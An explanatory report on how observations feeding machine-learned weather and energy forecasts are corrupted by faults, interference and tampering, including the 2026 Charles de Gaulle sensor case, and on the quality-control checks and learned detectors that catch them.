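# Detecting and correcting corrupted observations before they reach machine-learned forecasts

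## How observations reach a machine-learned forecast

Machine-learned forecasting predicts weather, electricity demand, river flow and similar quantities with models that learn from past data instead of solving physical equations. These models still need a description of present conditions, which comes from instruments such as thermometers, satellite sensors, electricity meters and river gauges. Instruments fail, radio interference distorts their signals, and people sometimes tamper with them. Forecasting centres therefore check incoming measurements, correct or discard the suspect ones, and try to limit the harm from bad values they miss.

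Weather forecasting has the best-documented checks for corrupted observations. Its data pass through several organisations before they reach a model, and each stage can reduce the effect of a bad value, hide it or spread it. The path of one air temperature reading from a weather station shows how.

### From the thermometer to the forecasting centre

An observation, written y, is a measurement together with its time and place. Here it is a temperature of 22 °C at noon, plus the station's position and height. A typical automatic station has an electrical resistance thermometer in a ventilated screen, up to two metres above the ground. A small computer converts the resistance into degrees and writes a report. National weather services run most of the stations that report internationally, while airports, road authorities and private companies run others. An ageing sensor, or anyone with physical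 access to the screen, can already corrupt the value at this stage. Errors in the time, position or height do similar damage. For example, a wrong height assigns a correct temperature to air at a different level.

The national service then encodes the report and sends it through the exchange network coordinated by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather. For decades this network was the Global Telecommunication System, which the internet-based WIS2 is now replacing. A relay computer can cut a message short or attach the wrong station number, and an intruder on that computer could change the temperature.

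Space agencies collect satellite measurements, calibrate them and send them out over dedicated networks (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, put the satellite share of all assimilated data at nearly 90% and count 49 contributing satellites from US agencies, 14 from European ones and 3 from Chinese ones. They consider this spread of ownership a security problem because the operators answer to different governments and no forecasting centre controls its own supply of data.

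Our station's report arrives at a centre such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that produces global forecasts. Software there gathers reports in many formats and converts them to a common one, in a cycle that repeats every ten minutes, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). There are too many observations to inspect by hand. Modigliani and colleagues report that ECMWF receives about 800 million a day and makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system. Rejected observations account for only part of the reduction, since centres also thin out dense satellite data in which neighbouring values carry much the same information.

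### The background and the first comparison

Quality control is the set of checks that accept, reject, flag or down-weight observations before or during their use. Some checks need only the report itself, such as a test for physically impossible temperatures. The more powerful checks need an independent estimate of what the thermometer should read.

That idea comes from the background, x_b, a short-range forecast, usually a few hours long, that the centre made before it used the new observation. Software interpolates this forecast to the station's position and time. This step is harder for a satellite, because the software must calculate the radiation the instrument would have received from the forecast atmosphere. The background departure is the observation minus the background's value for it. If our station reports 22 °C and the background there is 18 °C, the departure is 22 − 18 = +4 °C.

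*Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes these departures as the core of ECMWF's monitoring. Staff compile them by instrument, data type and region, and software automatically checks them for anomalies. Other centres publish similar statistics. If only one centre finds large departures for an instrument, the fault is probably in that centre's own processing, but if all of them do, the instrument is suspect.

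The comparison is fair in that the background has not yet used the reading under test. But the two are not fully independent, because earlier readings from the same thermometer helped shape earlier forecasts. A sensor that has read too warm for weeks may already have made the background somewhat too warm.

A 4 °C difference between a thermometer reading and the forecast does not show which is wrong. The thermometer may be faulty, or the forecast may have missed a warm wind.

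### Data assimilation in one variable

Data assimilation combines observations and the background into one estimate of the current state, weighting each by its expected error. This estimate is called the analysis, written x_a.

Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the background's error and σ_o that of the observation's error. Assume that both errors average zero and that they are independent of each other. The best estimate is then the temperature x that makes this sum as small as possible:

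J(x) = (x − x_b)²/σ_b² + (y − x)²/σ_o²

The first term grows as x moves away from the background, and the second grows as x moves away from the reading. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives the update:

x_a = x_b + K(y − x_b), with K = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_o²)

The factor K, the gain, is the fraction of the departure that the analysis takes over. It lies between 0 and 1. With a background of 18 °C, a reading of 22 °C and both error standard deviations equal to 1 °C, K is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and

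x_a = 18 + 0.5 × (22 − 18) = 20 °C.

A less trusted thermometer would count for less. With σ_o at 3 °C, K drops to 0.1 and the analysis to 18.4 °C.

The analysis also has an expected error, with variance (1 − K)σ_b². In the main example the variance is 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, smaller than that of either input. This improvement is the reason for doing assimilation, but it depends on the assumed errors being right. If the true temperature was 18 °C and the extra four degrees came from a fault, the analysis is 2 °C too warm, nearly three times its calculated standard deviation. K depends only on the two error sizes that the centre chose beforehand, so the update gives the reading the same weight of one half whether or not it is faulty.

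### From one station to the whole atmosphere

In a real system, x contains millions of values on a three-dimensional grid, and K is a very large matrix. Its entries describe how errors in one place or variable correlate with errors in others. A warm reading at one station therefore also raises the estimated temperature at nearby places without thermometers, and it can change the estimated wind and humidity. Centres differ in how they treat near-surface temperatures, and some pass them through a separate land-surface analysis, so the one-variable sum illustrates the principle more than it describes any particular centre's software.

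A single observation can affect a forecast beyond the place where it was measured. In an experiment at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), described in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) took two sets of 80 forecasts and assimilated one surface pressure reading from the North Pacific into one set. Six hours later, the two sets differed in the middle of the atmosphere, several kilometres above the instrument, and in NOAA's physical model a wave was spreading outwards from the instrument's position.

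ECMWF uses four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), which searches for the atmospheric state whose evolution over a window of several hours best fits both the background and the observations. The search requires many runs of the physical forecast model. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, cite a figure of roughly 40% of ECMWF's operational computing for assimilation. The new analysis starts the next short forecast, which becomes the next background, so part of the error from a bad observation can persist after the observation itself is no longer used.

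Errors in the analysis matter because the weather is chaotic. Gupta and colleagues write the growth of a forecast error as

‖δx_t‖ ≈ ‖δx_0‖ e^((λ + δλ)t)

where δx_0 is the error in the starting state, λ is the atmosphere's own growth rate and δλ is the extra growth from the model's faults. The atmospheric rate corresponds to a doubling about once a day. On that rule an initial error is eight times as large after three days. The rule describes the error of the whole state in its early growth, so it would be wrong to apply it to our two degrees at one station, many of which simply fade. It does explain why centres spend so much effort on the starting state.

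### Analysis and reanalysis as food for learned models

An AI weather model learns from a long archive of past analyses to predict the next state of the atmosphere, and it starts each forecast from the current analysis. Most developers train on a reanalysis, a consistent set of past analyses that a centre produces by running one version of its assimilation system over decades of stored observations. The usual choice is ECMWF's ERA5. Its successor, ERA6, is in production, and the first release is due in late 2027 (ECMWF, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

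A corrupted observation can do harm in two ways. If it enters today's analysis, it affects the forecasts that start from that analysis. If it enters the training archive, it can affect what the model learns, and so every later forecast, although one bad station among decades of data will seldom have a visible effect. A model can learn persistent biases, however. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) note in *WeatherNext 3* that analyses have known biases in precipitation and surface temperature, and that models trained only on analyses inherit them.

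Four models need a line each:

- GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network that passes information between points on a global mesh and produces a single forecast from two atmospheric states six hours apart.
- GenCast, also from Google, is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a forecast, and repeated runs give a range of possible outcomes.
- FourCastNet, from NVIDIA, was an early demonstration that a network with ERA5 as its training data could forecast the global weather ten days ahead. Its third version produces ensembles, meaning sets of forecasts that show the uncertainty.
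- AIFS, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, is ECMWF's own model, with a single-forecast version and an ensemble version.

ECMWF put the single version of AIFS into operation at the end of February 2025 and the 51-member ensemble on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026 it replaced both with version 2 and stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, FourCastNet and two other outside models (ECMWF, 2026). NOAA put AIGFS, a fine-tuned version of GraphCast, into operation in December 2025, according to its *Change Log*. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes two related systems, an ensemble of 31 GraphCast-type forecasts and a hybrid that adds 31 forecasts from the agency's physical model. Neither agency runs GenCast or FourCastNet operationally, but GenCast is relevant here because it was the target of the attack that Imgrund and colleagues published.

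All of these operational systems start from an analysis made by a physics-based system. At ECMWF, the same operational analysis supplies the initial conditions for both AIFS and the physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System. NOAA's AI ensemble also starts from the same states as its physical counterpart (NOAA, 2025). If our faulty thermometer has warmed the analysis, the physical and AI forecasts both start too warm, so their agreement is not evidence that the thermometer was right.

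AIFS takes in two-metre temperature as a field on a grid with a spacing of about 31 km. In the example, it receives something like 20 °C for the area around the station. It does not receive the 18 °C and 22 °C values behind that figure, or the name of the station, so it has no direct way to tell a sound analysis from one skewed by a broken instrument.

One reason to keep the physical system in the loop is that early attempts to do without it went badly. When Slivinski and colleagues replaced the physical model in an assimilation cycle with GraphCast and two other purely learned models, all three became unstable within four weeks. Learned replacements for the assimilation step itself have been more successful. Forecasts from the one built by Gupta and colleagues lose less than a day of useful range compared with forecasts from ERA5, but its errors for some upper-air fields are still about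 twice as large as the differences between ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA5.

A machine-learned forecast can get worse when the analysis it starts from differs from those it was trained on, even if that analysis is not corrupt in the ordinary sense. ECMWF upgraded its physical system in May 2026, which changed the character of its analyses. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that when version 1 of AIFS started from the new analyses in tests, its errors in two-metre temperature rose by up to 20%. Further training on the new analyses restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

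Google's operational WeatherNext 3 partly departs from the usual pattern by starting from two analyses plus the twelve latest hourly satellite images, which bypass assimilation. Rasp and colleagues estimate that the latest available global analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old, whereas the images are about one hour old. Temperatures from roughly 5,000 airport stations and about 15,000 stations in regional networks enter the model during training, as values it learns to predict. Direct-observation models forecast without any separate analysis, and ECMWF now runs a prototype in real time.

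Finally, the forecasts reach their users. National weather services adjust global forecasts to local conditions, often using past readings from the same stations, so errors from a faulty thermometer can enter again at this stage. Energy companies, airlines and emergency planners act on the results. Much of the public sees the forecasts only inside other products. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Maps and the Gemini assistant among these products.

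### Forecasts that skip the assimilation step

Outside weather forecasting, the path from sensor to model is often much shorter. An electricity demand forecast typically uses recent readings from meters or substations, the calendar and a temperature forecast. A wind-power forecast combines a weather forecast for the coming hours with recent output and wind speed from the turbines' own instruments. For rivers, a gauge measures water height, and hydrologists convert height into flow with a rating curve, which they fit to occasional direct measurements. A learned model then combines recent flow with measured and predicted rain.

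Grid operators, wind-farm owners and water agencies run these chains themselves, commonly with simple limits on plausible values and a rule for filling gaps. Some flood-forecasting services assimilate their gauge data, but many other systems have no background or gain and pass the reading to the model unchanged, which is equivalent to K = 1 in the one-variable update. If a utility feeds our station's 22 °C directly into its demand model, the input includes the full four-degree departure, whereas the weather centre's analysis included only two degrees of it.

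## What corrupts observations: faults, interference, tampering and calculated manipulation

The four extra degrees in the station example could come from a failing sensor, a person with a heater or an intruder on a relay computer. The cause matters because the repair depends on it, and because a person, unlike a broken sensor, can learn which checks exist and adapt to them.

| Kind of corruption | Cause | Usual trace in the data | Known cases |
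|---|---|---|---|
| Fault or drift | Broken, dirty or ageing equipment, or a wrong station height or position | Stuck, missing or impossible values, or a slow departure from neighbouring stations | Everyday |
| Interference | Radio signals from other users | Errors tied to one region and one frequency band | Everyday in some regions |
| Crude tampering | A person alters one sensor, or a few | A sudden local change that neighbouring stations lack | A handful |
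| Coordinated or calculated change | Someone alters many values together, or computes the changes that will move a forecast | Small changes that agree with one another | For weather forecasts, research only |

A forecasting centre never observes the cause, only the numbers, and the traces overlap more than the table suggests.

### Faults and drift

Many faults are easy to recognise. A frozen wind sensor reports calm air for hours, and a blocked rain gauge reports a dry day during a storm. Other faults cause errors that vary with the weather. If the fan in a thermometer screen stops, sunshine heats the still air around the sensor, so the station reads too warm on bright afternoons and almost correctly at night. An engineer who sees this pattern can often guess the cause without visiting the site.

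Drift is harder to detect, because the background can drift along with the sensor. Take the one-variable update from the previous section, with K = 0.5, and suppose that no other instrument covers the area, the weather stays constant and each forecast carries the last analysis error forward unchanged. If a sensor suddenly starts reading 4 °C too warm, the departure at the first analysis is 4 °C. The analysis moves halfway toward the reading, so the next departure is 2 °C, then 1 °C, then 0.5 °C. Within a few days the forecast agrees with the faulty sensor.

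Now let the sensor's error grow by a small amount d between analyses. Each analysis removes a fraction K of the departure and the drift adds d, so the departure D stops changing when K × D = d, or

D = d/K

A drift of 0.001 °C per analysis, with four analyses a day, adds up to about 1.5 °C in a year, yet the departure never exceeds 0.002 °C. Real systems do better because neighbouring stations and the physics of the model pull the background towards the truth. An isolated island station has less of that protection than one in a dense network.

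### Interference

Some weather satellites measure faint natural microwave radiation from the surface and the air. A transmitter on the same or a neighbouring frequency adds energy, which makes the scene look warmer than it is. Strong interference produces readings too high for any natural surface, which software can discard. Weak interference is harder to detect. Over the sea, at frequencies near 24 GHz, a little extra energy looks just like a little extra water vapour. The best clue is that the error returns whenever the satellite passes the same city or coast, and affects one channel more than the others. The European Space Agency's SMOS satellite, which measures soil moisture and ocean salinity, met strong interference after its launch in 2009, even though international rules reserve its frequency band for passive measurement.

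Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation can corrupt observations from weather balloons and aircraft. A weather balloon's instruments usually measure wind by tracking the balloon's drift with GPS or a similar system. When a jammer blocks the navigation signal, the wind values disappear while temperature and humidity readings continue. Spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit navigation signals, can do worse damage because the receiver may calculate a false position, so that a correct temperature is assigned to the wrong place. Spoofing can also distort an aircraft's wind reports, which its computer calculates from the difference between the aircraft's motion over the ground and its motion through the air. For example, an aircraft with a true ground speed of 250 metres per second and an airspeed of 230 has a tailwind of 20. If a false signal raises the measured ground speed to 260, the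 reported tailwind is 30, which is 50% too high.

Airlines and aviation regulators have reported widespread jamming of satellite navigation around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean since 2022. The jammers' operators mostly want to confuse drones and missiles, and damage to weather data is a side effect. But the jamming makes dozens of instruments in one region fail or shift together, and a coordinated attack on a forecast might look the same in the data.

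### The Charles de Gaulle case

The best-known case of suspected tampering concerns a weather station at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport run by Météo-France, the French national weather service. Polymarket, an American prediction market, used the station's readings to settle contracts on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Such a contract pays one dollar if its statement proves true and nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly the market's estimate of the probability that the statement is true.

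The first spike came on 6 April 2026, during an early warm spell. *Bulletin climatique avril 2026* (2026), from DRAAF Grand Est, the farm ministry's office in eastern France, dates the spell from 4 to 10 April. Temperatures at the airport had averaged 18 °C that afternoon. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the reading jumped to 22 °C at about 7 p.m. and then fell back. A Polymarket user won about $14,000 by betting on 22 °C.

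On 15 April, the station's temperature reading reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. Then the reading climbed from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply, according to station data reported in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake. The trader paid on average about half a cent per dollar of payout, which implies a chance of roughly one in 180. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the bet as a wager on a high of 22 °C, whereas Insurance Journal describes it as one against a high of 18 °C.

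People outside the weather service raised the alarm. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged both spikes, and bettors and independent meteorologists discussed them on a weather forum. Another report came from Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France employee who runs the weather company HD Rain. He watches this station closely because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when a reading meets a set condition. None of the press accounts mentions an automatic alarm at Météo-France, though the agency may have had one and not discussed it.

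Simple limits on plausible values would not have caught either spike. The *Fiche climatologique* for Roissy, the commune the airport is also named after, lists an April record of 28.6 °C and an average April maximum of 15.8 °C, so 22 °C is normal for a warm April day. The speed and isolation of the change were suspicious. An analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps, cited by NPR, found that no other station in the area recorded the 15 April spike.

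The drop in humidity is also consistent with a heat source close to the instruments. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. A loose wire in the thermometer would not by itself lower the relative humidity, and neither would someone changing only the temperature in the transmitted report.

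Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint for tampering with an automated data-processing system. According to The Connexion's *Are French weather forecasts being manipulated as part of a betting scam?*, it based the complaint on the sensor data and "physical observations of one of our instruments". The agency itself did not mention betting. The police opened an investigation.

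The rest is allegation or inference. Forum users suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed either. The link to the bettors is circumstantial. The winning stake on 15 April was 20 times the trader's usual one, and the trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Bets on the two days' contracts totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than double the usual volume for Paris. However, a strange reading late in the day would itself attract traders, which weakens the heavy volume as evidence. Public reporting names no suspect and mentions no arrest, charge or harm to a weather forecast.

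On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts with data from Le Bourget, another airport near the city, so they still depend on one site. In July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, and in August the company challenged the order in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). The case is about unlicensed gambling and will not establish what happened to the thermometer.

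Courts have dealt with similar acts elsewhere. In Colorado, two ranchers pleaded guilty over a scheme in the 2010s to disable rain gauges so that a federal insurance programme would pay them for drought. In 2017, a court in Xi'an, China, convicted environmental officials who had stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to make the city look cleaner. Both groups wanted to lower the recorded values, which did not require understanding a forecast model.

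### Who gains from a false reading

Trading in the climate and weather category of Kalshi, an American exchange, is on pace for $1.1 billion a year, up 500% on the year before, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026). The article presents these markets as much harder than most to exploit with inside information, since nobody controls the weather. But the contracts settle on weather measurements, which people can tamper with.

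The daily maximum is an especially weak choice of measurement because one brief peak decides it. An excess of 5 °C that lasts half an hour can raise the day's maximum by several degrees, but it raises the 24-hour mean by only 5 × 30/1,440, or about 0.1 °C. Another market provides good evidence that averaging removes the temptation to manipulate. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which settled on the price at a single instant. They found bursts of Bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds, followed by partial reversals, and identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million from the affected contracts in 79 days. In the 79 days after Polymarket switched to an average price over the final 60 seconds, the same accounts made about $8,000. Nobody has run the equivalent test on temperature contracts, and a person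 can heat a thermometer for an hour for less money than a trader needs to hold up the price of Bitcoin for a minute.

A bettor at the airport needs only a false reading, whereas a manipulator in energy trading targets the forecast itself. One more degree Fahrenheit on a hot summer day can add hundreds of megawatts to a city's electricity demand, according to *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026). The four-degree Celsius error in our example is about seven degrees Fahrenheit. A utility that fed this error straight into its demand model could buy far too much power for the next day, and a trader who knew about the error could sell the utility that power. Traders could exploit errors in wind forecasts in the same way. No public case shows a trader manipulating forecasts like this.

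Corrupting a public forecast to move betting prices may be less rewarding than it seems. Crosier found that, in six of seven American cities, Kalshi's prices predicted the next day's high temperature better than the best single public forecast did. Between updates, the public forecast moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it. Traders who already rely on other information would probably not follow a corrupted forecast very far.

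An attacker with no bet to win could still corrupt observations to try to trigger a false flood or storm warning, or to keep a real storm out of the forecast. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that military reliance on AI analysis makes corrupting data an attractive strategy, with consequences for civilian data too. Weather services have disclosed no sabotage of this kind. Even tampering with an airport sensor to win a small bet creates a safety risk, because pilots and air traffic controllers use its readings for take-offs and landings.

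### Coordinated and calculated changes

Someone with a hairdryer can alter one station's reading, but moving a forecast for a whole region requires changing many observations, each by little enough to escape notice. Suppose an attacker adds 0.5 °C to 100 stations whose readings normally scatter around the background with a standard deviation of 1 °C. No single station looks odd, and comparing neighbours doesn't help because their readings have shifted too. The shift is easier to detect in the average difference from the background across all 100 stations. If their errors are independent, that average has a standard deviation of only 1/√100 = 0.1 °C, so a shift of 0.5 °C is five standard deviations. But a warm air mass that the background missed would shift the average in the same way.

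A calculated attack uses the forecast model to work out which small changes will grow. Imgrund and colleagues showed in experiments that this can work against an AI weather model, but nobody has reported such an attack on an operational forecast. Outside weather forecasting, attackers have falsified several sensor readings at once. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings to the operators of an Iranian uranium plant while it damaged the centrifuges.

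An attacker would also need access to the data, and the obvious precedent is a breach at NOAA. In November 2014 the agency confirmed that an internet-based attack had compromised four of its websites in recent weeks. NOAA had taken systems offline for what it then called unscheduled maintenance, which interrupted some services, including part of the supply of satellite data. The agency said it still delivered its forecasts to the public. Frank Wolf, then a member of Congress, said NOAA had blamed hackers from China, but the agency did not publicly name a culprit.

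NOAA reported no altered observations, and as far as anyone has disclosed, the breach only delayed or withheld data. Missing data are much easier to handle than falsified data, because a forecasting centre notices the gap and can use other instruments. Still, outsiders did enter the computer systems of an agency whose satellites supply forecasting centres around the world. Altering measurements in transit would have required control of different systems and some knowledge of data formats, and the incident is not evidence that the intruders could have done it.

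### Live inputs and training records

All the cases so far concern live inputs, the observations used to make the current forecast. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the records a model learns from, and its effects last until the developers clean the archive and retrain the model.

The defender of an archive has more time, though. A forecasting centre must judge an observation within hours, whereas the producer of a reanalysis can compare it with earlier and later observations, including reports that arrived late. But many developers train on the same few archives, so a change that passed those checks would reach many models.

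A corrupted reading can also end up in training data. If a future model learns from airport readings for April 2026, as WeatherNext 3 did from earlier ones, the two Paris spikes may be among its targets unless someone has removed them. They could matter in a small local model, particularly at the extremes, because a false record high may be the only example the model has at that temperature, and a flexible model will fit it. This contamination would be accidental, since whoever heated the sensor presumably had no interest in training data.

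Researchers in other fields of machine learning have poisoned models, for example by planting a rare pattern that later triggers a chosen output. No public case involves an operational weather model.

### Two hard cases

A genuine record temperature can look more like a fault than a faked reading does. The *Fiche climatologique* for Roissy lists new records for February (20.8 °C on 25 February 2026) and May (32.0 °C on 30 May), both more than 12 °C above the average maximum for the month. The disputed 22 °C in April was only about 6 °C above that month's average maximum, so a check based on distance from normal would rank the suspected fake as the least unusual of the three.

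Other stations and the pace of the change are better guides to whether an extreme reading is genuine. The May record came at the end of a long hot spell. DRAAF Grand Est's *Bulletin climatique mai 2026* (2026) reports that temperatures ran 2 to 8 °C above normal from 21 to 31 May and that a great many monthly records fell. Heating one sensor with a hairdryer could not produce that pattern. Comparison with neighbours can mislead, though, because some genuine extremes are very local. In a heat burst, air sinks out of a dying thunderstorm and warms as it is compressed. One station can then warm by several degrees within minutes while its humidity collapses, which is very close to the trace at Charles de Gaulle. Strong gusts and a jump in air pressure usually accompany a heat burst, so the station's other instruments can help to tell it from tampering. A true record fits none of the four kinds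 of corruption, because the observation is right and the background is wrong. Any scheme that sorts large departures by cause has to allow for that possibility.

The second case is a slow change around a station. Suppose a town spreads around a thermometer that once stood in a field, and over twenty years the night-time readings rise by 1 °C relative to the surrounding countryside. The instrument has no fault, and a newly calibrated thermometer beside it would give the same reading, but the record looks like sensor drift. An analyst can tell the two causes apart without a site visit by comparing calm, clear nights with windy, cloudy ones. Buildings and asphalt warm the air much more on calm, clear nights, whereas an ageing sensor usually errs by a similar amount in both conditions.

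Whether the warmer readings count as corrupt depends on their use. A utility that forecasts electricity demand in that town needs them as they are. A global model needs one value to represent a whole grid box, and for that purpose the town's temperature, though measured correctly, is now about a degree too high on many nights.

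## What counts as an anomaly, and how it is detected

An anomaly is an observation that differs from an expected value by more than a chosen limit. Either the observation or the expectation may be wrong. Whether an observation counts as an anomaly also depends on what it is compared with. For example, a thermometer in a growing town can be anomalous compared with its rural neighbours but not with another thermometer on the same street.

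The expectation can come from physical limits, the station's own recent readings, its neighbours or the background. *A machine learning approach using autoencoders to perform quality control* (Spohn, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) summarises World Meteorological Organization guidance, which adds expert judgement and long-term statistics to these sources. Software usually starts with checks that need only a single report and little computation, then compares the report with other stations and forecasts.

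### Checks that need only the station

The simplest expectation is that a value falls within physical limits. A sample configuration in JCSDA's *Quality Control in UFO*, the manual for an American data assimilation package, accepts satellite brightness temperatures, which express measured radiation as the temperature of an ideal emitter, between 100 and 500 kelvin. Limits this wide catch a garbled message that reports zero kelvin, but not a wrong value that is physically plausible. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) describes how some Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above freezing with a minus sign from March to May 2007, so that a true 8 °C became an equally plausible −8 °C.

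A step check compares each reading with the one before. At Charles de Gaulle the temperature rose by 5 °C in 12 minutes, so a limit of 3 °C in a quarter of an hour would have flagged it. That limit would also flag many thunderstorms and cold fronts. A step check also detects only the jump itself, so if a sensor jumps by 5 °C and stays there, every later reading passes.

A stuck-value check flags readings that stay constant for an implausibly long time. The time limit depends on the variable, because wind speed can stay at zero for hours on a calm night, but a thermometer that records every minute should show small changes. Software does this more thoroughly than people. Spohn and colleagues found that human reviewers at Met Éireann, the Irish weather service, often flagged only the first and last minute of a run of bad values.

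Each station in Ireland's main network also has two sensors for every variable. Because both measure the same air, a difference between their readings points to a failing sensor rather than a change in the weather. For the same reason, comparing them would not detect a hairdryer that warmed both.

### Neighbours

Suppose five stations near ours report 17.4, 17.8, 18.0, 18.3 and 18.5 °C, after a correction for height. Their mean is 18.0 °C and their standard deviation is about 0.4 °C, so our 22 °C reading is more than nine standard deviations above the mean. Five values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so a careful check would set a minimum for it of, say, 1 °C. The reading is then four standard deviations above the mean, which is still a clear anomaly.

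Titan, a free software library from the Norwegian weather service, groups nearby stations for such comparisons. It needs at least three stations, and preferably five, within a set radius. According to Spohn and colleagues, Ireland's official stations are too far apart for this. In an internal study, Met Éireann instead tried Titan on 2020 data from Netatmo home weather stations. The results were encouraging in Dublin and Cork, but the rural north-west had too few stations. Home stations also vary in quality. In a 2019 test, EUMETNET, a network of European weather services, found their temperatures and pressures fairly predictable but their winds troublesome, especially where the sensor was badly placed.

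### The background and the standardised departure

The background supplies an expectation even where a station has no neighbours. But a departure of 4 °C means little until one knows how large departures normally are. Write the reading as the truth plus an error e_o, and the background as the truth plus an error e_b. The truth cancels in the difference:

y − x_b = e_o − e_b

If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the departure has a standard deviation of √(σ_o² + σ_b²). Dividing by this gives the standardised departure:

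z = (y − x_b)/√(σ_o² + σ_b²)

For our station, with both error sizes at 1 °C, z = (22 − 18)/√2 ≈ 2.8, so the reading passes if the limit is 3, the value in JCSDA's example. Some checks divide by the observation's error alone, in which case the reading scores 4 and fails. If a nearby front makes the forecast uncertain by 3 °C instead of 1 °C, the first score falls to 4/√10, or about 1.3.

ECMWF has used looser limits than 3. Tavolato and Isaksen give a typical value of about 5 before September 2009 and about 15 afterwards for most measurements from balloons, aircraft, ships and surface stations. For our thermometer, a limit of 5 would reject readings above 25.1 °C, and a limit of 15 only those above 39.2 °C. ECMWF could use the looser limit because a later step reduces the weight of outlying observations.

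A high score can also come from the way the model represents the ground. In the pressure data that Tavolato and Isaksen examined, many departures of five to ten standard deviations came from stations in Alpine valleys. The model's terrain is too smooth to include small valleys, so its ground there is higher than the real stations. The barometers worked correctly, but the model could not make good use of their readings.

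### Monitoring and alarms

A single score of 2.8 is unremarkable, but if a station scores about 2.8 at every report for ten days, either the instrument or the model almost certainly has a persistent fault there. Long-term monitoring may catch more faults than checks on single readings. Tavolato and Isaksen examined 18 months of ECMWF departures and found very little sign of gross errors after removing stations and satellite channels with persistent faults. Their explanation is that automatic instruments tend either to work normally or to be wrong all the time.

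ECMWF therefore runs automatic alarms on groups of observations, such as one satellite channel over one region. Dahoui, Bormann and colleagues (2020), in *Recent developments in the automatic checking of Earth system observations*, describe how these alarms worked before the centre turned to machine learning. For each group, the software tracks statistics such as the number of observations and the spread of their departures. It sets "soft" limits, which detect sudden changes, using data from the past ten days, excluding the latest two. It leaves out the lowest tenth and highest fifth of past values so that old faults do not widen the limits. "Hard" limits, which detect slow drift, are based on a longer record and change about every three months.

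In 2020 ECMWF did not apply hard limits to weather stations, balloons and other instruments that measure on the spot. The soft limits adapt quickly to a lasting change, so if a thermometer suddenly read 4 °C too warm, its readings could trigger alarms for some days and then be treated as normal.

The pattern of departures helps staff to tell whether the instrument or the forecast is at fault. If a satellite channel is anomalous in every region, the instrument is the likely cause. If only one region or two neighbouring ones are affected, the cause is probably something else. The software also checks how much the members of an ensemble differ, because a wide spread suggests that the background is unreliable. In October 2018 it flagged an infrared channel over Antarctica. The instrument was working, but the background had not captured the unusually low methane levels and relatively warm stratosphere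 there.

Real faults often affect only part of an instrument. According to its log of data events, ECMWF stopped using one channel of a microwave sounder on the European satellite Metop-C on 15 January 2026 because the channel's noise was increasing. On 24 March it excluded a different channel of the same type of sounder on Metop-B because that channel's quality had degraded.

Fixed statistical rules misjudge the severity of some of these events. When a statistic barely varies from day to day, even a harmless change is many times its usual variation. Dahoui (2023) explains in *Use of machine learning for the detection and classification of observation anomalies* that the alarms then sometimes label a moderate change as severe. This was one reason ECMWF designed a learned replacement.

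### Learned detectors

Many learned detectors are trained to compress normal data into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. They then measure the reconstruction error, which tends to be larger for unusual data.

Principal component analysis does this with straight-line patterns. For two nearby thermometers that nearly always warm and cool together, it can keep only that shared pattern. If both are 4 °C above normal, the method rebuilds (4, 4) exactly. If only the first is, the method projects (4, 0) onto the shared pattern and gets (2, 2). The squared error is then 2² + (−2)² = 8, and the method flags the pair. The error does not show which thermometer caused the disagreement.

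An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same compression but can capture curved patterns as well as straight ones. For time series, developers often build it from long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, which carry forward information from earlier readings.

An isolation forest, which needs no reconstruction, splits the data at random values of randomly chosen variables until each reading is separated from the rest. An unusual reading takes few splits to separate because few others are close to it, and its score comes from the average number of splits over many random trees. Niu and colleagues tested this and other methods on crowd-sourced rainfall data in 2021.

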